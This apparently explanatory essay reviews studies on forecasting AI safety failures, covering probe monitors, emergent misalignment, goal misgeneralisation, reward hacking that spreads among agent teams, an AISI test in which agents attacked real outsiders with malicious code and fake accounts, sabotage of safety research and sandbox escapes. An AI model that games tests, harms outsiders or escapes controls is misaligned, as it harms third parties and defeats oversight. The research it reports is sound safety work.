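Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail. In summer, many lakes have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops sharply, and someone who took readings only in the warm water above it could badly misjudge the temperature below.

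A small test set can also miss the rare queries that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told a small language model to keep a password secret and then attacked it with a mix of prompts. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer against that model. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one about 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, the straight line fitted to it describes only the ordinary attacks, but the worst case in deployment comes from the optimised ones.

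They built that example to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real conversations. Using toxic prompts that people sent to ChatGPT, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

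Jones and colleagues had found that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain both results. Random noise in a small test set usually pushes the forecast up, while a missing kind of query pushes it down. Anthropic's queries for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably more alike than messages from thousands of different users, which would be a harder and more relevant test.

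If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make the forecast accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. However, the training sets must be large enough to contain the rare kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

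### Safety measures that change with model size

The rare-behaviour forecasts hold the model fixed and increase the number of queries. Two studies from 2026 instead examine how a safety metric changes as models get larger, which is closer to a scaling law.

In October, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful text. Developers use them as cheap monitors. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using six datasets that covered false statements, sycophancy (siding with a user who is wrong), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and malicious requests hidden in documents. They measured a probe's error E as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful example below a harmless one, so that guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labelled examples,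 the error followed

E = AN^(−α)

where N is the language model's size in billions of parameters, A is the error at one billion, and α sets how fast the error falls. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%, and it fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters.

Wu and Wei fitted the law, and a second law for the number of labels, to the smaller models in a family. They then recorded a prediction for the next size before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the real error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. The laws could also help with practical decisions, such as which probe to use. For one 32-billion-parameter model, they predicted that a more elaborate probe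 would overtake a simple one at 9,300 labels, and it did at 9,100.

These are real forecasts of a safety quantity, but they are easier than the best forecasts of loss because the next model up was often only about twice as large, as in the steps from 7 to 14 billion parameters and from 32 to 72 billion. A forecast that is off by 0.02 also matters more as probes improve, since 0.02 is over a third of the 0.056 probe error that the largest Qwen2.5 model reached. Doubling the model's size multiplied the probe error by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another, so a developer who changed to a new design would have to start measuring again.

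The error E is an average over pairs of examples. A monitor that read a billion harmless messages a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise ten million false alarms, so the developer would have to set a much stricter threshold. Two probes with the same E can miss very different numbers of harmful messages at that threshold. Fitting the law also requires labelled examples of the harm. Researchers can collect a million labels for harmful requests, but they have no similar set of examples of a model secretly preparing to escape.

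The other study found that safety can improve with model size and still fall behind. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave language models written planning tasks for imaginary robots. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The models could read about the child, but the instructions didn't say which actions were dangerous.

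Zhang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of 18 open models on 1,044 hard tasks. The models ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters.

| Share of tasks in which the plan | Change for each tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| achieves the goal | +26.8 points |
| achieves the goal safely | +12.0 points |
| achieves the goal but causes danger | +14.8 points |
| avoids danger, whether or not it would work | +4.5 points |

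Safe success therefore rose at 0.45 times the rate of planning ability, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.55. The third row, the difference between the first two, is the most worrying. Larger models completed more tasks safely, but the number of dangerous plans that would work grew faster. Danger avoidance rose at only 0.17 times the rate of planning ability. Small models often seem harmless on such a test because their plans don't work.

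The share of tasks that a model completed safely was very close to the share it could complete multiplied by the share in which it avoided danger. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 405-billion-parameter one, the share it could complete rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share in which it avoided danger rose only from 41% to 52%, so nearly all the improvement in safe completion came from better planning.

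The trend fitted the open models reasonably well but would have been badly wrong as a forecast for all models, because it depends heavily on how models are trained. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to avoid danger as often as GPT-5, the best closed model they tested, which did so in 81% of tasks at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5 is not that large. Two of Google's Gemini models reached 74% and 72%, while other closed models and open reasoning models stayed below 57%. Something in how companies trained GPT-5 and the two Gemini models mattered far more than size, but the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to tell what it was.

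### How much of the gap do these results close?

These studies rule out the broadest version of the claim about the measured regime. Researchers can measure how often models give dangerous instructions, how well monitors catch harmful text and how often plans endanger people, and all of these follow patterns regular enough for at least rough forecasts. The fitted line for rare behaviours is a direct attempt to extrapolate from averages to the tail, one of the five departures from measured conditions. It works well enough to be useful when the queries stay the same.

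How much this matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the harmful act is the answer itself. The model can give the same answer in a test as in real use, and testers can then delete it, so the argument that catastrophe requires options that tests lack is weak here. The main gaps are rare kinds of query and attackers who adapt, both of which Schwarzer and Niekum describe. Developers can narrow these gaps by collecting more varied queries, but a forecast that may be off by a factor of 50 is a poor basis for deciding that a weapon-making answer is rare enough.

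Takeover by the AI is different, because the test leaves out the opportunity for it. Simulating deployment removes an obvious clue that the model is being tested. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. But the simulation replays conversations that people had with earlier, weaker models, which presumably contained few or no real chances to seize power. Williams and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do. With agents, letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum have a similar worry about importance sampling, since deliberately bringing out many severe failures may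 be dangerous even in a test.

A larger test set helps when the dangerous kind of query is rare. If optimised attacks make up 0.3% of prompts, increasing the test set from 44 prompts to 2,000 would almost guarantee that it included a few. But no safe test, however large, can include a real chance to take over. If a model recognises simulated chances and turns them down, a line fitted to its elicitation probabilities could correctly forecast its behaviour in a billion more simulations and still be no guide to what it would do with a real chance.

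## Does trained behaviour carry over to unfamiliar inputs?

A real chance to take over is only one kind of unfamiliar input, and most other kinds are safe to test. Researchers can train a model on images from some hospitals and test it on images from others, or train one on coding tasks and ask it for financial advice. If trained behaviour usually carries over across such distribution shifts, we have some reason to expect it to carry over to dangerous inputs too.

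### Accuracy on the line

The best-known regularity of this kind comes from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models. They tested them on new images from the training source and on images from a shifted source, such as wildlife cameras in other places or satellite pictures from later years. Models scored lower on the shifted images, but by such a regular amount that a model's ordinary accuracy was often enough to work out its shifted accuracy:

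Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an increase from 98% to 99% is a larger step than one from 50% to 51%. The constants a and b must be fitted for each pair of sources. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets 78% of the shifted images right, one with 95% gets 87%, and one with 99% gets 97%.

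The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on a rebuilt version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models of satellite images. Changing a model's size or settings, training it longer or giving it more data moved the model along the line but hardly ever off it. Even much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line as neural networks.

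Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception. The Camelyon17 dataset tests whether models can detect breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that wasn't in their training data, which may stain and scan its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new one.

Later work found cases where the line slopes downward. For *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained the last layer of several Camelyon17 networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within a single network, more training often raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The paper also reports similar reversals in four of five other datasets. The cause is a cue that helps with one source and misleads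 with another, like the grass behind the cows, so the better a model learns the cue, the worse it does after the shift. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared too narrow a range of models and mixed networks with different starting points.

Averaging over the shifted images can also hide a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for images on which better models did worse, then checked the result on models not used in the search. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The size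 of such subsets varied a lot, and in one collection of drawings and photographs the subset contained only about 6% of the images.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that if models exactly fit wrong labels in the training data, this can reverse the slope of the line relating accuracy on familiar inputs to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears so often because popular test sets leave out the changes in misleading cues that would break it.

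Accuracy on the line is therefore a real regularity that can hold across a distribution shift, but somebody has to check it for each new shift, using a sample of shifted images with correct labels. A hospital can collect such a sample before it relies on a model, but developers can't collect a sample of real chances for a model to take over.

### Still competent, but with the wrong goal

On unfamiliar inputs, a model may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal that nobody intended. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures. Researchers call the second one goal misgeneralisation, and it is more dangerous because an incompetent model is unlikely to carry out a complicated plan.

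Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran and dodged enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's score which one it had learned.

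Even the score on the new levels can be misleading, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

A surprisingly small change to training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when researchers placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. This is encouraging because the agent pursued the right goal even when the coin was far outside the range of positions it had seen.

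But the researchers knew to move the coin because they had noticed that it was always at the right-hand wall, and they could move it safely. A language model's training must contain many such pairings that nobody has listed. And no safe example can distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that follows them only until it has a real chance to take over.

### Emergent misalignment

The CoinRun agent's mistake was confined to one game. In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally found a much broader change while fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model a little further on a small dataset). The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues,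 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity.

Two comparisons suggest that the flaws alone weren't the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational. The second comparison is more interesting because the model still learned to write flawed code, but the apparent reason for writing it was different.

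Fine-tuning on wrong answers can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found this in GPT-4o for every set of wrong answers tested, on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports data were tested on 168 prompts about other subjects, and 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers respectively were misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on wrong advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%, though some of the test questions were about safety and harm, which are fairly close to the training data.

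The effect can also nearly vanish. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat into similar training data, only one of six small models became noticeably misaligned, at 18%.

These rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and how bad an answer has to be to count as misaligned. Many studies use fewer than ten questions. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and applied it to eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways, so a developer couldn't tell from the rate alone whether to expect insults or help with a weapon.

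### Why it happens, and whether anyone predicted it

Owain Evans, who leads the team that discovered emergent misalignment, thinks the model is probably playing a role. In his interview with Qureshi (2026), he explains that a chatbot is a language model simulating a character, the helpful assistant. If fine-tuning shows the assistant secretly writing dangerous code, the model has to simulate a character who would do that. Hardly anyone in the text the model learned from is kind and honest about everything except Python, so a character who is malicious in general is a more likely fit.

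Some direct evidence supports this. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans's team also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. But Evans says nobody has a full explanation.

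Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts before any fine-tuning, averaged it, and measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning.

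Li and colleagues also found that changing the format of the data from ordinary advice to code, while keeping the same content, cut misalignment by about half on average. When they told a model to act as an evil character, its malice showed no relation to distance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character in every context.

The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. Evans's team trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes were poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This is consistent with both a malicious character that appears only in certain contexts and misbehaviour that spreads to nearby prompts. Domingues and colleagues say the rival explanations make competing predictions,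 but that nobody can yet test them against one another because researchers have supported each with different models and data.

Apparently nobody predicted the effect. Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the experts found it highly unexpected. Steinhardt's rough score of 8 out of 10 for how well networks generalise would not have helped predict it either. The model generalised very widely from its data, but in a direction its trainers hadn't considered.

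Researchers have since become better at predicting where the misbehaviour will appear. The distance measure is one example. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These results are useful, but they came after people knew what to look for. Li and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best correlation, although many other layers also worked. Their measure ranks prompts by risk but doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave. Someone also has to suspect that a dataset is harmful before thinking to measure distances from it.

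The seafood model also shows that safety tests can miss misalignment. Most of its training data was harmless, and it would pass any test that didn't mention the sea. Evans's team found the same problem with other remedies, including further training on good examples. The models looked almost entirely aligned on ordinary questions but often misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. The five models in *Activation Oracles* that seemed unaffected might also misbehave on such prompts, since the researchers measured their misalignment with only ten general prompts.

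### Training on stories about well-behaved AIs

If a little bad data can make a model worse across many kinds of task, perhaps the right data could bring equally broad improvements. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a version of this idea. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The study was prompted by the worry that, because training text includes many stories about AIs that turn against people, models might learn to behave like those AIs.

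The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, about AIs that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out the usual safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

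| Type of test | What the tests contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple-choice questions about AIs in situations like those in the documents | The version trained on good AIs did best and the one trained on bad AIs did worst |
| Chat | Seven tests, including deception in real conversations and a blackmail scenario | Both versions trained on documents did as well as the third or better, and mostly scored alike |
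| Agentic | Tests for secret rule-breaking, and coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

The effect was weaker on tests that were less like the documents. Even among the multiple-choice questions, the gap was smaller for questions taken from a textbook than for those that researchers had used to produce the documents. On one chat test, about concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI's researchers don't have a good explanation, but they suggest that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may make a model more alert to it, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later.

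A developer who had tested with only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the method worked. But the study covers one model size and one kind of document, and the researchers think that different data, or more data, might work better.

The amount of training data is a poor predictor of how broadly it will affect a model. Training on 6,000 answers changed GPT-4o broadly, while 230,000 documents had little effect here. The order of training may explain the difference. Betley and colleagues tested their model straight after fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI put a long stage of reinforcement learning between the documents and the tests, and this stage affected the chat and agentic scores more than the documents did. It may also matter that the insecure code was in the assistant's own answers, while the documents were about other AIs.

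### Fixes that did carry over

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's research programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept improving their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem without ever seeing the test questions.

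Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't known about. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, the agents had worked with ordinary text, while the new benchmark involved using tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the new benchmark for all ten problems.

The multi-turn audits were a stricter test, because Chen and colleagues hadn't used them to choose the methods. In these audits, another AI invents a new scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst thing the model does. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every problem and conversation length.

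The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. For deception, the larger model had roughly 9 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, and it also did better in the audits. Chen and colleagues repeated the training on each larger model, so this result doesn't show whether one model's trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar inputs.

Variety seems to have mattered, as it did in CoinRun. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. OpenAI's documents, by contrast, all contained much the same kind of story.

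The test inputs still differed only modestly from the training inputs. Five turns of conversation are far from days of work with real tools, and Chen and colleagues note that some harmful behaviour may appear only in work that long. Agents also can't reduce a problem until it has a benchmark, so the method can't help with a failure nobody has thought of. And the researchers didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that largely removed the effect of OpenAI's documents.

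### How good would be good enough?

Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers is a useful way to think about this mixed record. He compares picking a picture that contains a cat from a set of pictures with picking an action that fits the model's instructions from a set of possible actions. Current methods can train a model to do the first task well even on somewhat unfamiliar pictures, and he sees no reason in principle why the second should be much harder, provided that the training examples are correct and the AI isn't deliberately deceiving its developers.

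He also argues that an AI's motives can be strange without being dangerous. Suppose an AI has learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". It matches honesty in training but differs in some unusual cases. The difference matters only if it shows up on a dangerous input that the AI actually receives, and if the AI then seeks power instead of doing something odd but harmless.

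This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that imperfect generalisation guarantees disaster. Accuracy on the line and the automated researchers' results both support it, since they show training carrying over to new cases, though imperfectly. But the comparison with classifiers also includes Camelyon17, where models that did equally well in ordinary tests ranged from excellent to useless at a new hospital. Whether AI motives will generalise more like the satellite-image classifiers or the tissue-sample classifiers is an empirical question that Carlsmith wants researchers to study much more.

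Some of these failures are harmful. Domingues and colleagues mention an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy. Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks when Anthropic trained it in a realistic setting. When the company had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

The main objection is still the harm that rare errors could do, and Carlsmith himself says that standards of reliability should be "radically higher" for an AI that might destroy the world. He expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue on strange inputs, people could use the other copies to deal with them. That would work for isolated failures, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a mention of the sea makes every copy of the seafood model go wrong.

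The standard would be much higher for dangerous inputs. As a rough calculation, suppose an AI will meet 1,000 of them, and people want a 99% chance that it behaves safely every time. If failures are independent, it can fail on at most about one in 100,000 of them. On the earlier example line, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, reaching that rate on shifted inputs would require an ordinary failure rate of about one in a million. Developers would need millions of tests to confirm even the ordinary rate, and they couldn't know that −0.5 was right without a record of how AIs had behaved on dangerous inputs.

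## Do tests predict how agents and groups of agents behave?

When OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, the model's multiple-choice answers improved but its behavior in agentic tests did not. Good answers may therefore be weak evidence that a model will act well. Many safety tests still score one reply at a time, while an agent may take hundreds of actions on a single job, and some of those actions affect people outside the conversation.

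### What changes when a model acts

Harmful actions add up over a long job, just as ordinary errors do. If a model does something harmful in one step out of 10,000, and the steps are independent, about 5% of 500-step jobs will include at least one harmful step.

Tools affect how often a model's inclinations lead to harm. Suppose an agent would try something forbidden in 60% of jobs, but nine times out of ten it lacks an account or permission it needs. A tester who counts completed violations would find them in 6% of jobs. Better tools could raise that figure to 60% without changing the model's inclinations.

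An agent's actions can also have effects that a tester can't undo, such as an email sent to a stranger. Testers therefore usually simulate the outside world, and the rate at which an agent does something in the simulation may differ from the rate in the real world.

When agents work together, each one's output becomes part of the others' input, so an agent's behaviour affects which prompts it later receives. A tester who measures one agent on a fixed set of prompts assumes there is no such effect. Once one agent does something unusual, the others may receive inputs that the test set didn't contain.

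### One cheat in a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this last effect. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

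Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

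When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing each teammate's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

The cheats in those teams arose on their own, so the comparison could partly reflect differences between the problems, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

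| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat had a large effect on all three models. But gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind the 7% and 94% figures, already cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, probably because of a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Part of the rise from 7% to 94% therefore came from the wording of the instructions.

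Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when they saw an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But cheating also spread without acceptance. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

The habit also carried over to new work within the same conversation. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

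In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code the check had accepted. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

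When the honest agents warned others about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In small teams, timing mattered a great deal. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted.

These numbers don't apply to AI agents in general, because cheating varied with the model and the problem. The network results, including the 94%, come only from gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of companies in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks cheated.

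### Why the single-agent rate wasn't enough

A rate measured on agents working alone leaves out how they respond to one another. Suppose an agent cheats 2% of the time if none of its six neighbours cheated in the previous round, and 44% of the time if at least one did. If a share x of agents cheat in one round, scattered at random, the share in the next round is

0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − x)⁶)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of six neighbours cheated. The table compares these agents with a second group that also cheat 2% of the time on their own, but only 10% of the time after a neighbour has cheated.

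| Round | Share cheating if a neighbour's cheat raises the rate to 44% | Share cheating if it raises the rate to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 16% | 3% |
| 4 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 39% | 4% |
| Eventually | 42% | 4% |

A tester who examined the agents one at a time would find both groups equally safe. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% more precisely. They wouldn't measure how agents respond when a neighbour cheats, which a tester can learn only by showing agents an example of cheating.

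A group's behaviour may become predictable once somebody has measured how its agents respond to accepted cheats. In Vaid's planted records, cheating rose with the number of accepted cheats in all three models. An accepted cheat also increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Group size mattered little by itself, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. This looks like the beginning of a regularity about groups, with constants that depend on the model, the instructions and the problem, much as a scaling law's constants depend on the training recipe. Researchers could test this by fitting the response in small teams and recording a prediction for a much larger network before running it.

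Cases outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which agents were working on mathematical proofs, and one found a way to redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. But agents that find a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about another swarm, whose agents probably wouldn't have found the message board that spread the bad behaviour unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

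### What a model said about harm, and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and asked them to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. This is much more serious than cheating on a faulty test, which does little damage.

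Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, with the company's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI (2026) reported in October that no harm resulted.

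Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information might have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation with increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. With 16 pieces of this evidence added to its notes, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

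A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have got a correct answer but wrongly predicted how the model would behave. Five of the six other models in the replays, all but Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends somewhat on the question, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

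They think Mythos 5 was engaging in something like motivated reasoning. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For example, it often took a file meant for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use those tools too. As the task went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated. If that pattern is common, a rate measured early in a task will underestimate the rate later on.

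Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is to blame, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this. Their evidence also comes only from cybersecurity challenges, and a model's behaviour in one agentic test can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four older models work as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

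### Does misconduct rise with capability?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Company | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
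| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

OpenAI's models misbehaved more with each generation. Anyone extrapolating from only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would have expected the same of Anthropic's models, and would have overestimated Mythos 5.1's misbehavior by a factor of at least 200.

Anthropic's own sandbox tests point to the same conclusion. A sandbox is a computer environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found its later model Mythos 5.2 less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

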